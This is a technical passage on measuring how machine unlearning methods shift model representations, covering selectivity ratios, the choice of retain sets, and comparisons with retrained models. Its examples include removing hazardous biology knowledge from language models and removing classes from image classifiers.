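Their training results are more informative. They used Adaptive RMU, a variant in which the size of the random target depends on the size of each forget text's original representation. With WikiText as the retain set and layer 7 as the target layer, Adaptive RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 23.7%. With the same settings but WMDP's own retain corpora, accuracy was still 62.6%.

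Dang and colleagues repeated this for every layer from 3 to 31. At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 64.6%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. At the other three, layers 6, 8 and 10, it did forget, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to between 29.3% and 38.3%.

This is probably because the two parts of the loss conflict when a phrase occurs in both corpora. The forget term pushes the phrase's representation towards the random target, while the retain term, which has a weight of 1,200, holds it in place. The retain data used in training can therefore change both the numerator and the denominator of a selectivity ratio, while retain data used only for measurement can change just the denominator.

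Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, made the same comparison with more tuning and also tested their own method, SRMU. SRMU compares each activation coordinate's average on the forget set, $v_f$, with its average on the retain set, $v_r$. The best-performing version weights each coordinate by roughly $\log(1 + v_f/v_r)$, so training concentrates on the coordinates that are more active on forget texts. A different retain set would therefore lead SRMU to edit different coordinates.

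The table gives their accuracies in per cent for Zephyr-7B, which scored 54.7% on WMDP (the average of biology and cybersecurity) and 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning. The last two columns give the ratio of points lost on WMDP to points lost on MMLU, calculated from these figures.

| Method | WikiText: WMDP | WikiText: MMLU | Same domain: WMDP | Same domain: MMLU | Loss ratio, WikiText | Loss ratio, same domain |
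|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 | 19.6 | 2.8 |

The fall from 16.4 to 1.5 has a different cause from the fall from 12 to 2 in the opening example. There, the evaluator measured one unlearned model in two ways. Here, the test stayed the same and the training data changed, so each row compares two different unlearned models. The high loss ratios are also imprecise because the MMLU losses are small. If RMU had lost half a point more on MMLU, its ratio would have been about 12.5 instead of 16.4. If it had lost half a point less, the ratio would have been about 23.9.

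When Chen and colleagues replaced WikiText with closer retain data, MMLU accuracy got worse, probably because they also removed much of the protection for ordinary general text. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and most have little to do with biology papers or GitHub passages. They report only overall MMLU accuracy, so their results don't show whether the closer data protected neighbouring subjects such as college biology.

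Using WikiText as the retain set doesn't protect everything outside the forget set either. Dang and colleagues also used it when removing economics, law and physics with Adaptive RMU. At layer 7, accuracy on the other MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. When the forget data came from WMDP, MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 55.0%. This is consistent with WikiText protecting distant subjects much better than neighbouring ones, although the forget corpora also differ in other ways.

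### A neighbouring domain that training leaves out

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* has a cleaner design because it keeps the adjacent domain separate from the retain set throughout. It divides English Wikipedia by topic. Biology articles are the forget set and make up about 3.7% of the training tokens. The adjacent domain covers medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set covers the remaining topics, including history, geography and culture. The unlearning methods train on forget and retain articles but never on adjacent ones.

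The experiment used six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same articles. In five of them, biology articles could update only a small section of the network for a set portion of training, from the last fifth in one model to all of it in another. The longer this restriction lasted, the more separate biology became from the other domains inside the model.

Three methods were then used to unlearn biology from each model: RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their original values. To compare the models fairly, the paper measures how much the loss on other text has risen when the loss on biology has risen by 0.4.

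| Method | Retain damage in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated models | The same comparison for adjacent damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularisation | about 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

Unlearning damaged the adjacent domain more than the retain set. The paper gives two reasons: adjacent articles are closer to biology, and no part of the loss protects them. The design can't show how much each contributes, because every adjacent article is both closer and unprotected. Testing a distant topic that was also left out of training, like the cookery posts in the earlier example, would have helped separate the two effects.

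These results show that the closeness of two domains depends on the model as well as the texts. The articles were the same for all six models, but the damage differed by up to fourfold. If representation shifts followed the same pattern as the losses, a neighbouring domain with a ratio of 2 in an entangled model could have a ratio of 8 in a well separated one. This is a guess, because the paper measures the distance between domains only before unlearning.

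Topic labels were also an imperfect guide to content. The special training was meant to separate biology from everything else, but it also moved the retain and adjacent domains slightly apart. The paper's tentative explanation is that adjacent articles contain biology that the labels missed. A medical article about influenza, for example, could be labelled "medicine" and still be partly about viruses. Some apparent damage to adjacent domains may therefore be removal of the target knowledge.

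### Harmless questions next to forgotten material

In all these experiments, each text belongs to either the forget side or the retain side, but real prompts can contain both. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unlearned model could still answer a harmless question when hazardous material appeared beside it.

In one test, they replaced a wrong answer to an MMLU question with something related to the forget set. For example, a question about keloids, a kind of scar, had "SARS-CoV-2" as one of its wrong options. In another, they put a complete WMDP question and its answer before an unrelated MMLU question, such as one about abstract algebra, and scored only the MMLU answer. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

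| Model | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU with an altered option | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

RMU lost 1.6 points on ordinary questions but 26.4 on mixed prompts, where a WMDP question came first. RMU-LAT, which adds adversarial training to RMU, did slightly better on ordinary questions and even worse on mixed prompts. RA², Ling and colleagues' own method, moves forget representations towards nearby retain representations instead of a random target. It lost 13.7 points on mixed prompts.

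The damage is sometimes visible in ordinary accuracy, without mixed prompts. On Qwen3-8B, RMU cut ordinary MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 57.3%, though accuracy after a WMDP question fell further, from 73.0% to 44.5%.

Settings chosen using ordinary retain data can therefore perform badly on mixed prompts. When Ling and colleagues reduced the weight on RA²'s retain loss from 260 to 80, accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 55.3% on ordinary MMLU, but from 43.0% to 29.3% on the mixed prompts. A version of RA² that reversed the direction of the push scored 57.1% on ordinary MMLU, slightly better than the normal version, but only 24.0% on the mixed prompts.

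A model could reasonably become less helpful when a prompt contains hazardous biology and the final question also asks for hazardous knowledge. This is harder to defend when the final question is about algebra, and a developer who wanted that behaviour could train the model to refuse clearly. Ling and colleagues asked an RMU-trained model which pigment makes plants green. It answered "chlorophyll" to the plain question but produced gibberish when the question followed an introduction that mentioned biosecurity.

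Ling and colleagues measured accuracy, so the results don't show how far the representations of the harmless questions moved. An evaluator could measure this by running each harmless question through both models twice, once alone and once after a hazardous question, and comparing only the representations of the harmless question's tokens. Later tokens in a language model draw on the vectors of earlier ones, so a large shift in the hazardous part could well spread to the rest of the prompt, which a ratio based only on separate retain texts would not detect.

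### When the nearest examples suffer least

Retain data closer to the forget set is not always damaged more. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) expected closer data to suffer more damage and built a test to measure the effect, but most of their results suggest the opposite.

ResNet-18 was trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 5,000 of these were then chosen at random to forget. Each forgotten image was matched to the retained image of the same class with the most similar representation in the original model, which gave 4,575 distinct nearest neighbours. The unlearning methods reset up to 30% of the network's parameters and retrained them on the retain set. The baseline chose the parameters that mattered most for the forget set, while the new variants also accounted for how much each parameter mattered for the retain set.

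Damage was measured as the retrained model's accuracy minus the unlearned model's. In 10 of the 11 conditions, this gap was smaller for the nearest neighbours than for the retain set as a whole. For the baseline, it was 0.31 percentage points for the nearest neighbours and 0.49 for the whole retain set.

However, the gaps are tiny. The retrained model classified every retained image correctly, so a gap of 0.31 points means about 14 errors among the 4,575 nearest neighbours, compared with about 22 at the rate for the whole retain set. The 11 conditions also share one original model and one forget set, so they are not independent confirmations.

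The paper is also inconsistent about the baseline's gap on the nearest neighbours, which is 0.31 in the results table but 0.49 in the discussion. This affects its claim that the new variants consistently reduce damage, because all ten improve on the baseline if the gap is 0.49, but four do worse if it is 0.31.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the nearest neighbours are typical images. The network can easily relearn an ordinary photograph of a ship because the retain set contains many like it, whereas few retained images resemble an unusual photograph. Choosing images that are similar to the forgotten ones therefore also selects images that are easy to classify.

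Two features of the experiment make this result hard to apply to hazardous biology. First, the methods retrained the network on data that included the nearest neighbours, which protected them directly. Second, the forget set was a random sample of images from all ten classes, and the network was still supposed to recognise those classes. The retrained model still classified 86.32% of the forgotten images correctly. Features that help with a forgotten ship also help with a retained one, so the two sets did not conflict. A conflict does arise when a developer wants a model to lose virology but keep general biology.

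The experiment still shows why an evaluator needs to measure damage to neighbours instead of assuming it, and why a comparison with the retrained model can matter. The paper's preferred version of the method lowered test accuracy on cats from 78.3% to 68.9%, and on ships only from 94.9% to 93.4%. Retraining lowered accuracy on cats slightly more, to 67.4%. Without that comparison, the drop on cats would look like heavy damage to a class that the network easily confuses with others.

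### Should shared knowledge move at all?

When the forget and retain data overlap, the right retain shift is no longer obvious. Jeung and colleagues designed the DUSK benchmark for this problem. Its five documents describe 120 fictional professors, 60 of whom appear in every document. Each document also describes 12 professors who appear in no other. The documents have different styles, such as an interview or a career timeline. The task is to forget one document's wording and its 12 unique professors while keeping the facts about the 60 shared professors.

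Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents to make the original model, and on the other four to make the retrained model. They asked questions about each kind of professor and scored from 0 to 100 how closely the answers matched the correct wording.

| Model or method | Unique to the forgotten document | Shared | Unique to the other documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
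| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Retraining left the score for answers about shared professors almost unchanged, so unlearning should do the same. None of the nine methods came close to this. RMU did best on shared knowledge, with 74.0, but it forgot the least about the unique professors. Relative to the retrained model, eight of the nine methods lost more of the shared knowledge than of the knowledge unique to the other documents, while RMU lost about the same amount of each.

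It is less clear how much the representations of shared material should change. A retrained model learned about each shared professor from four descriptions instead of five, so its representations may differ somewhat from the original model's even though it gives the same answers. The forgotten document's exact wording should also lose its influence. Some change is therefore compatible with correct unlearning. With DUSK, an evaluator could measure how far retraining moves the shared professors' representations and use that as the standard.

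Overlap causes a further problem because it affects the numerator too. Sixty of the 72 professors in the forgotten document also appear in the other documents. Suppose a careful edit shifts the 12 unique professors by 0.60 and everything else by 0.05, while a careless edit shifts all 72 by 0.60 and the professors found only in the other documents by 0.05.

| | Careful edit | Careless edit |
|---|---|---|
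| Average shift on the forgotten document | 0.142 | 0.60 |
| Shift on professors unique to the other documents | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ratio for the whole forgotten document | 2.8 | 12 |
| Shift on shared professors | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of unique to shared professors | 12 | 1 |

The usual ratio is much higher for the careless edit, which disturbs all the shared knowledge. The careful edit has a low ratio because it leaves most of the forgotten document alone, as it should. Dividing the shift for the unique professors by the shift for the shared ones ranks the edits correctly.

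For this calculation, the evaluator should ask about the shared professors in new words, because reusing the forgotten document's sentences would test the facts the model should keep together with the wording it should forget.

Real data rarely comes with such clear labels. A developer who wants to remove a newspaper's articles would have to work out which facts appear elsewhere in trillions of words. An evaluator can at least check a sample of the forget set by hand, estimate how much of it is shared with the retain data, and avoid treating a high ratio as a good result if the overlap is large.

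### Reporting several retain sets

An evaluator can measure several retain sets instead of relying on one, and list them in order of closeness to the forget data. The table extends the example at the start of the section. The forget shift is 0.60 throughout, and the values for the additional sets are invented.

| Retain set | Used in training? | Retain shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles from the training run | Yes | 0.03 | 20 |
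| Fresh encyclopaedia articles | Same corpus, different texts | 0.05 | 12 |
| Chemistry papers | No | 0.12 | 5 |
| General biology papers | No | 0.30 | 2 |
| General biology questions after a virology question | No | 0.48 | 1.25 |

The evaluator should use the original model to rank the retain sets by their distance from the forget set, measured for example with MMD or sliced Wasserstein distance, because unlearning could change which set is closest. Word overlap or an expert's judgement could give a different order. The CIFAR-10 results show that the closest set need not move the most, so the order is a prediction to test against the measured shifts.

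A single number summarizing this table depends heavily on how it is calculated. The five ratios average 8.1, but dividing 0.60 by the average retain shift gives 3.1, and the worst case is 1.25. Averages also hide damage to a single subject, such as RMU's damage to virology on MMLU.

The worst case is therefore worth reporting alongside the average, but it is sensitive to noise. With 20 small retain sets, the lowest ratio will partly reflect chance in sampling. The evaluator can use half the texts to find the worst set and the other half to measure its ratio. This removes the bias, because the errors that made a set look worst in the first half won't carry over to the second.

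Plotting the forget shift against the neighbouring domain's shift shows more than either summary. Each line through the origin corresponds to one ratio, and a point's distance from the origin shows the size of the shifts, which the ratio leaves out. The evaluator can run each method at several strengths to get a curve, then compare the curves at the same forget shift.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* has graphs of this kind, but plots changes in loss instead of shifts. Each curve shows the best trade-offs found across four to six settings of a method, with five runs per setting. The paper constructs the curves for retain and adjacent damage separately, so the settings that look best on one graph might not look best on the other. A developer has to choose a single setting for the final model, and labelling the points by setting would show how much damage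 that choice does in both domains.

Without a curve, it is hard to compare methods at the same level of damage. Jeung and colleagues tried to do so by stopping each method after the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) in which the score on professors unique to the retained documents fell below 70. But the final scores ranged from 50.7 to 69.6, so part of the difference in shared knowledge may come from how far each method's score fell below 70.

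### Choosing the retain sets in advance

An evaluator who picks the retain set after seeing the results can make almost any method look selective. The simplest way is to measure the ratio with both the encyclopaedia and general biology as retain data, then publish only the ratio of 12, which would still be correctly calculated.

This can happen without any intention to mislead. An evaluator might try ten general corpora, notice that some give "unstable" results, and keep the one that looks cleanest. Suppose all ten have a true retain shift of 0.05, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.01. The lowest measurement will typically be about 0.035, which raises the ratio from 12 to about 17. The effect can be much larger if the corpora truly differ in closeness.

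Filtering the texts can have the same effect. WMDP's biology retain corpus leaves out papers that match certain keywords, which is sensible for training because it reduces the conflict between the two losses. But applying the same filter to the test data removes many of the papers closest to the forget set, which are probably the ones where unlearning does the most damage. The ratio would then look better even though the model had not changed.

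To prevent this, the evaluator can write down the retain sets, filters, sample sizes, layer and distance before unlearning starts. The plan should include at least one neighbouring domain and specify how the evaluator will combine the results and which retain data the method may use in training. If the evaluator later finds a good reason to add another corpus, they can report the new result separately and give the reason.

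Developers can still choose the retain data badly when they fix it in advance. A developer could commit to an encyclopaedia from the beginning and get a ratio of 12 without cheating. Announcing the exact texts also lets a developer train the method to keep performance on those texts unchanged. It is safer to announce only the domains and keep the texts private until training has finished, preferably with someone other than the developer selecting them.

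## Did the representations move to the right place?

A selectivity ratio measures how far the representations moved from those of the original model. But the usual standard of removal is the retrained model, and an edit can move the forget data's representations a long way without bringing them closer to the retrained model's.

Suppose a representation is a single number. The original model puts the forget data at 10, and the retrained model puts it at 8. Method A moves it to 4, method B to 8.5 and method C to 12. Retraining and all three methods move the retain data by 0.5.

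| | Forget position | Forget shift | Retain shift | Ratio | Distance from retrained position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Retrained model | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Method A | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 |
| Method B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Method C | 12 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |

Method A has by far the highest ratio, but it ends twice as far from the retrained position as the original model was. Method B has the lowest ratio and ends closest. Method C has the same ratio as retraining, but it moves the forget data in the wrong direction.

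Correct removal can produce an even lower ratio than method B's. If retraining moved the retain data by 2 instead of 0.5, the ratio for retraining would be 1. A low ratio is also likely when the forget data closely resembles the retain data. A network that never trained on ten photographs of ships will represent them much as the original network did, because it learned the same features from thousands of other ship photographs.

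With longer vectors, an edit can also go off at an angle. Let $R$ be the size of the unlearning shift divided by the size of the retraining shift, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The distance left to the retrained position, as a multiple of the retraining shift, is then

$$e = \sqrt{1 + R^2 - 2Rc}.$$

The original model has $e = 1$, so an edit with a higher value is worse than no edit. Method A over-adjusts ($R = 3$, $e = 2$) and method B under-adjusts ($R = 0.75$, $e = 0.25$). Method C's edit is the right size but in the opposite direction ($c = -1$, $e = 2$). Direction matters a good deal, since with a cosine of 0.9 even an edit of the best possible size leaves 44% of the distance.

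### Direction and size in practice

Yong and colleagues measured both quantities for seven unlearning methods. They made a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class and averaged the vectors that enter the final classifier, separately for the forget and the retain images. They then compared how each method moved these averages with how retraining moved them. The first four columns of numbers are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them. The last column is the method's selectivity ratio divided by retraining's.

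| Method | Forget: cosine | Forget: relative size | Retain: cosine | Retain: relative size | Forget: distance left ($e$) | Ratio relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 0.945 | 1.07 | −0.345 | 4.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.916 | 1.17 | −0.305 | 4.61 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| UNSIR | 0.720 | 1.74 | 0.206 | 7.28 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
| Amnesiac | 0.795 | 1.61 | 0.432 | 1.78 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
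| SSD | 0.911 | 1.31 | −0.389 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| POUR-P | 0.854 | 1.09 | 0.468 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| POUR-D | 0.884 | 1.10 | 0.074 | 1.19 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

On the forget images, every method moved the representations in roughly the same direction as retraining did, but too far, though SCRUB and the two POUR methods overshot by only 7 to 10%. Most methods went wrong on the retain images. SCRUB moved their average representation 4.58 times as far as retraining did, and partly in the opposite direction, so it ended up about five times as far from the retrained model's average as the original model's was.

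Retraining was more selective than six of the seven methods, so correct removal doesn't always have a low ratio. A method can also nearly match retraining's ratio without moving the representations to the right place. Amnesiac's ratio was within 9% of retraining's because it over-adjusted on the forget and retain sets by similar amounts, but its forget average ended no closer to the retrained model than it started. SCRUB and UNSIR have almost the same relative ratio, although SCRUB kept 98.98% accuracy on the retain classes and UNSIR only 27.55%.

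These figures are averages, which can hide a lot of movement by individual images. Yong and colleagues therefore also used CKA, which ignores shared movement and compares how the images relate to one another. On the forget images, the original model's CKA with the retrained models was 0.580. POUR-D raised it to 0.630, POUR-P to 0.627 and SSD to 0.603. The other four methods lowered it, with SCRUB at 0.517, Boundary Shrink at 0.443, Amnesiac at 0.087 and UNSIR at 0.017. SCRUB brought the average of the forget images closest to the right place but made their arrangement around that average slightly worse.

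Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining error is structured. They split each vector into a part along the direction of retraining and a part perpendicular to it. For every method, the part along this direction resembled the retrained models less than the perpendicular part did. Because any single direction might give a low CKA, they compared the result with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that connect pairs of retrained models. The pattern was clearest for the two POUR methods and the original model, whose similarity to the retrained models was below both sets of comparisons along the direction of retraining and above both in the perpendicular part. The claim is weak for SSD, which was near the middle of the random directions, and for UNSIR and Amnesiac, which matched poorly everywhere.

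The same imbalance between forget and retain images mostly reappeared with CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a larger ResNet and a small vision transformer, though each of those tests used only one retrained model. The imbalance also depends on the layer. In the first three of the four ResNet-18 layers that Yong and colleagues examined, the cosines were close to zero, and even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one.

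### Retrained models differ from one another

Two developers who remove the same data and retrain will get different networks, because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples. "The retrained position" is therefore a spread of positions.

An evaluator can measure this spread by retraining several times with different random seeds and calculating the chosen distance between every pair of retrained models. The unlearned model differs detectably from retraining if its distance to the retrained models falls outside the range of those pairwise distances. In the line example, five retrained models might put the forget data at 7.5, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.5. Method B, at 8.5, would be indistinguishable from retraining, and method A, at 4, would still be far off.

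Yong and colleagues used ten retrained models, which make 45 pairs. Each model appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent measurements. To account for this, they resampled whole models 10,000 times and counted how often the unlearned model fell outside the resulting interval. They called a difference detected if this happened at least 95% of the time. For CKA on the forget images, the interval from all ten models ran from 0.777 to 0.836, well above the best unlearned model's 0.630.

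An eleventh retrained model, used as a check, passed on five of the six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, the direction of the forget shift. Six of the seven unlearning methods differed detectably on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, differed on four and was inconclusive on the two that used retain images. As Yong and colleagues point out, staying inside the intervals would not prove that a model had forgotten completely, because the test would only have failed to find a difference.

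Chance also affects the retain cosines more than the table suggests. The eleventh model's retain shift had an average cosine of only 0.543 with those of the other ten, compared with 0.956 on the forget images. Suppose that removing the class had no systematic effect on the retain average, so that the original model $o$ and two retrained models $r_1$ and $r_2$ were just three random draws around the same centre, with variance $\sigma^2$. Both shifts start from the same $o$, and so

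$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(r_1-o)\cdot(r_2-o)]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert r_1-o\rVert^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5.$$

The observed 0.543 is hardly higher, so most of the retain shift in retraining may be run-to-run variation, which an unlearning method has no reason to copy. A method that did not move the retain images at all would have an infinite selectivity ratio and would "under-adjust" relative to retraining, but that should not count against it. SCRUB's shift is 4.58 times the retraining shift, which is too large to excuse in this way, though it evidently did little harm to accuracy.

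Training a second group of models on all the data, with different seeds, would help separate the effect of removing the forget data from the effect of changing the seed. If these models differ from one another on the retain set as much as they differ from the retrained models, removing the forget data has had no measurable effect there.

The coordinates of separately trained networks also need not correspond. If two networks learn the same two features in opposite order, one may represent an input as (3, 1) and the other as (1, 3). The networks can give identical answers even though these vectors are 2.8 apart. Swapping or rotating one network's coordinates doesn't change CKA, but it can change displacements and cosines. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably kept the coordinates roughly aligned and allowed them to compare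 directions.

### Other comparisons with retrained models

*RULER* avoids the coordinate problem by giving the original and the retrained model the same random starting weights. It compares records one at a time, which suits a request to delete a few people's data. For each forget record, it calculates the cosine similarity between the unlearned model's vector and the retrained model's. It averages these similarities and subtracts the median similarity for retain records. The result, $M_2$, should be about zero if the unlearned model matches the retrained one equally well on both sets, and negative if the forget records match less well.

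The main experiments used a small network on ten tabular datasets, such as income and credit records. Four unlearning methods removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and removal fraction, and statistically significant in 10, although attacks on the models' outputs suggested that unlearning had worked. On average, unlearning also made the forget records' representations less similar to the retrained model's.

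However, the effect is tiny (between −0.0008 and −0.0047) and depends on how RULER calculates it. Subtracting a median from a mean gives a negative number whenever both sets have the same long tail of poorly matched records, even if unlearning was perfect. With the mean for both sets, only 3 of the 12 results remained significant and 5 changed sign. RULER's defence is that $M_2$ is close to zero for pairs of retrained models. But those pairs had different starting weights, so their similarities may not have had the same tail.

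$M_2$ also depends on the training procedure. The main experiments trained on all records at once, to remove the randomness of small batches. When RULER repeated the 5% test with ordinary batches, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods and lost significance for the fourth. Nearly all large networks train in batches, so $M_2$ is not much use for them in this form.

In *PURGE*, Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) instead compared whole sets of vectors, using the Fréchet distance between the unlearned and the retrained network's features on the forget images. Their method, PURGE, alters each training step so that it should not raise the loss on retain data. On one class of CIFAR-10, they tested three versions that pushed the network's answers towards different targets. A membership inference attack tries to identify training examples. The attack score is the probability that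 it ranks a training image of the class above an unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Version | Cosine similarity before and after unlearning | Fréchet distance to retrained network | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.841 | 102.3 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Typical answers on retain data | 0.742 | 195.7 | 0.496 |
| Equal probability for every class | 0.430 | 412.8 | 0.469 |

The further a version moved from the original network, the further it ended from the retrained one. Jawandhia and colleagues elsewhere treat low similarity to the original as a sign of strong erasure, which would reverse the ranking. The line example showed the same problem, and here it occurs in a real network.

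Three versions of one method, mostly run with a single seed, can't establish a rule. Jawandhia and colleagues give no Fréchet distance for the original network or for a second retrained one, so it is unclear whether any version ended up closer to the retrained network than it started, or how small a distance to expect. An attack score of 0.25 reveals as much as 0.75, because the attacker can reverse the ranking. The version whose features were closest to the retrained network's therefore leaked the most information through its outputs.

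Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, worked at a much larger scale, unlearning 100 randomly chosen classes from networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, they used CKA to compare each unlearned network with the retrained network and the original. Every method they tested produced a network more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn produced networks with very low similarity to both, so their representations had changed a lot without becoming close to those of the retrained network.

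Several of the other methods still had accuracies close to the retrained network's. Kim and colleagues suspected that these methods mainly changed the final classifier, and tested this by rerunning them on the last layer alone. The resulting features were very similar to those from full unlearning, and the accuracies differed little.

An unlearned network should resemble the original somewhat, because it starts from the original's weights and inherits the random effects of its training. A retrained network has different random effects, so even a second network trained on all 1,000 classes would have a CKA below 1 with the original. Comparing several retrained networks with each other would strengthen the result by showing how similar two correct networks usually are.

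Kim and colleagues point out that random classes also make the test easy. If a network forgets one breed of dog and keeps many others, the retrained network will still have good features for dogs, so the unlearned network's features need to change little. They therefore propose forgetting classes that resemble a later task. If that task uses a collection of 200 bird species, for example, they forget the 100 ImageNet classes most relevant to it. The retrained network should then have noticeably poorer features for birds, and an unlearned network has to change its features to match.

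Their combined score for features multiplies the CKA with the retrained network by one minus an accuracy gap. This gap is the difference between the two networks' accuracies when a nearest-neighbour classifier uses their features on new datasets. A CKA of 0.80 and an accuracy gap of 5 points give 0.76. The score measures where the features end up but not selectivity, because it does not separate forget data from retain data.

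### Can an evaluator do without a retrained model?

RULER includes a measure, $M_4$, that needs only the unlearned model. For each forget record, it finds the most similar retain record. It then computes the share of retain records whose own nearest retain neighbour is no closer than this. A forget record that blends in should score about 0.50. RULER interprets a higher value as a trace of memorisation and a lower one as over-displacement, meaning that unlearning pushed the record too far from the rest.

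$M_4$ detects over-displacement well. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, the original ResNet-18 networks scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the randomly chosen forget images already blended in. After unlearning, the scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retain data, and to between 0.11 and 0.37 with SCRUB. The forget images now stood out, the opposite of what someone requesting deletion wants. A selectivity ratio might well have given this movement a good score.

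Values above 0.50 are harder to interpret. Within each tabular dataset, the retrained models scored about the same as the unlearned ones. The unlearned models averaged about 0.60 on the breast cancer data, for example, and RULER attributes such differences to the shape of the dataset rather than the unlearning method. So the right target is the score a retrained model would get, and 0.50 is only a guess at that score.

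The same doubt applies to RULER's most striking result. Networks trained to classify the gender of faces scored 0.94 when the forget set contained all the photographs of certain people (1% of the data). RULER presents this as evidence that the networks had memorised identities. But the score means that these photographs lay unusually close to photographs of other people, which could also happen if the faces were typical.

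In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) treat closeness between the representations of forgotten and retained data as a sign of success. When they trained a network on nine CIFAR-10 classes, its representations of images from the tenth were scattered among the classes those images most resembled. After the network had also trained on the tenth class, these representations formed their own cluster. Unlearning the class should reverse this and scatter them among the other classes again.

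Their measure, dimensional alignment (DA), finds the main directions of the retain features and calculates how much of the forget features lies along them. With $F_f$ as the matrix of forget features, one column per image, and $U$ as the matrix whose columns are the main retain directions,

$$\text{DA} = \frac{\lVert F_fF_f^{\top}UU^{\top}\rVert_F}{\lVert F_fF_f^{\top}\rVert_F}.$$

Suppose all the retain features lie along the horizontal axis and the only forget image is at (3, 4). DA is then 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and the axis. Moving the image to (4, 3) raises DA to 0.8.

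In every setting Seo and colleagues tested, the retrained networks had a higher DA than the originals: 0.79 against 0.34 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 against 0.50 on CIFAR-100, and 0.73 against 0.59 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB reached 0.41 and plain fine-tuning on retain images reached 0.60. Seo and colleagues' own method matched the retrained value of 0.79, but it trains the network directly to increase DA, so this is weak evidence in its favour.

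DA can also be high when the features are poor. A network that gave every image the same features would score 1. A less extreme case on Tiny ImageNet was EU-k, a method that retrains the last few layers from scratch, here on a small sample of retain images. Its DA of 0.77 was close to the retrained network's 0.73, but a linear probe on its features recognised only 19.1% of the retain images, compared with 58.0% for the retrained network. DA also does not measure how far the features move along a direction that the retain data already uses. In the line example, which has only one direction, all the methods would score 1.

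DA and $M_4$ can score the same movement differently because each assumes a different kind of forgetting. When a class is forgotten, its representations must stop forming a separate cluster, so moving closer to the retain data is usually right. Randomly chosen records never had their own cluster, and their representations should stay near those of similar records. Without a retrained model, an evaluator has to know in advance which case applies, and even then has no exact target.

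### When retraining is too expensive or has no clear meaning

Retraining small networks takes little time. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models in 3,519 seconds in total, just under an hour, on one A100 graphics processor, and used them to evaluate all seven methods. But each deletion request with a different forget set requires a new group of retrained models. RULER acknowledges that comparisons with a retrained model suit occasional audits better than routine checks. A developer who retrained for each request could release the retrained model instead of an unlearned one.

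Retraining a large language model even once is usually infeasible. But if the forget data entered only during fine-tuning, the evaluator can repeat just that stage without it, as TOFU does. Yong and colleagues suggest the same approach for models with published weights, and note that it does not work for data from the original pretraining.

Hazardous knowledge is a harder case, because someone first has to decide which texts count as hazardous. Different choices would produce models that, when retrained without those texts, represent virology differently, so there is no single retrained model to compare the unlearned model's representations with.

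I also doubt that a developer in this situation should want to match a retrained model. Someone who asks for the deletion of personal data wants the model to be as if it had never been trained on the data, and overshooting may draw attention to the deleted records. But a developer who wants to keep a model from helping with bioweapons has no particular reason to stop where retraining would have stopped, since even a retrained model might infer some of the hazardous material. Method A's final position at 4 could then be acceptable if the hazardous knowledge is really gone and general biology is intact, but the distance from a retrained model doesn't show whether either condition holds.

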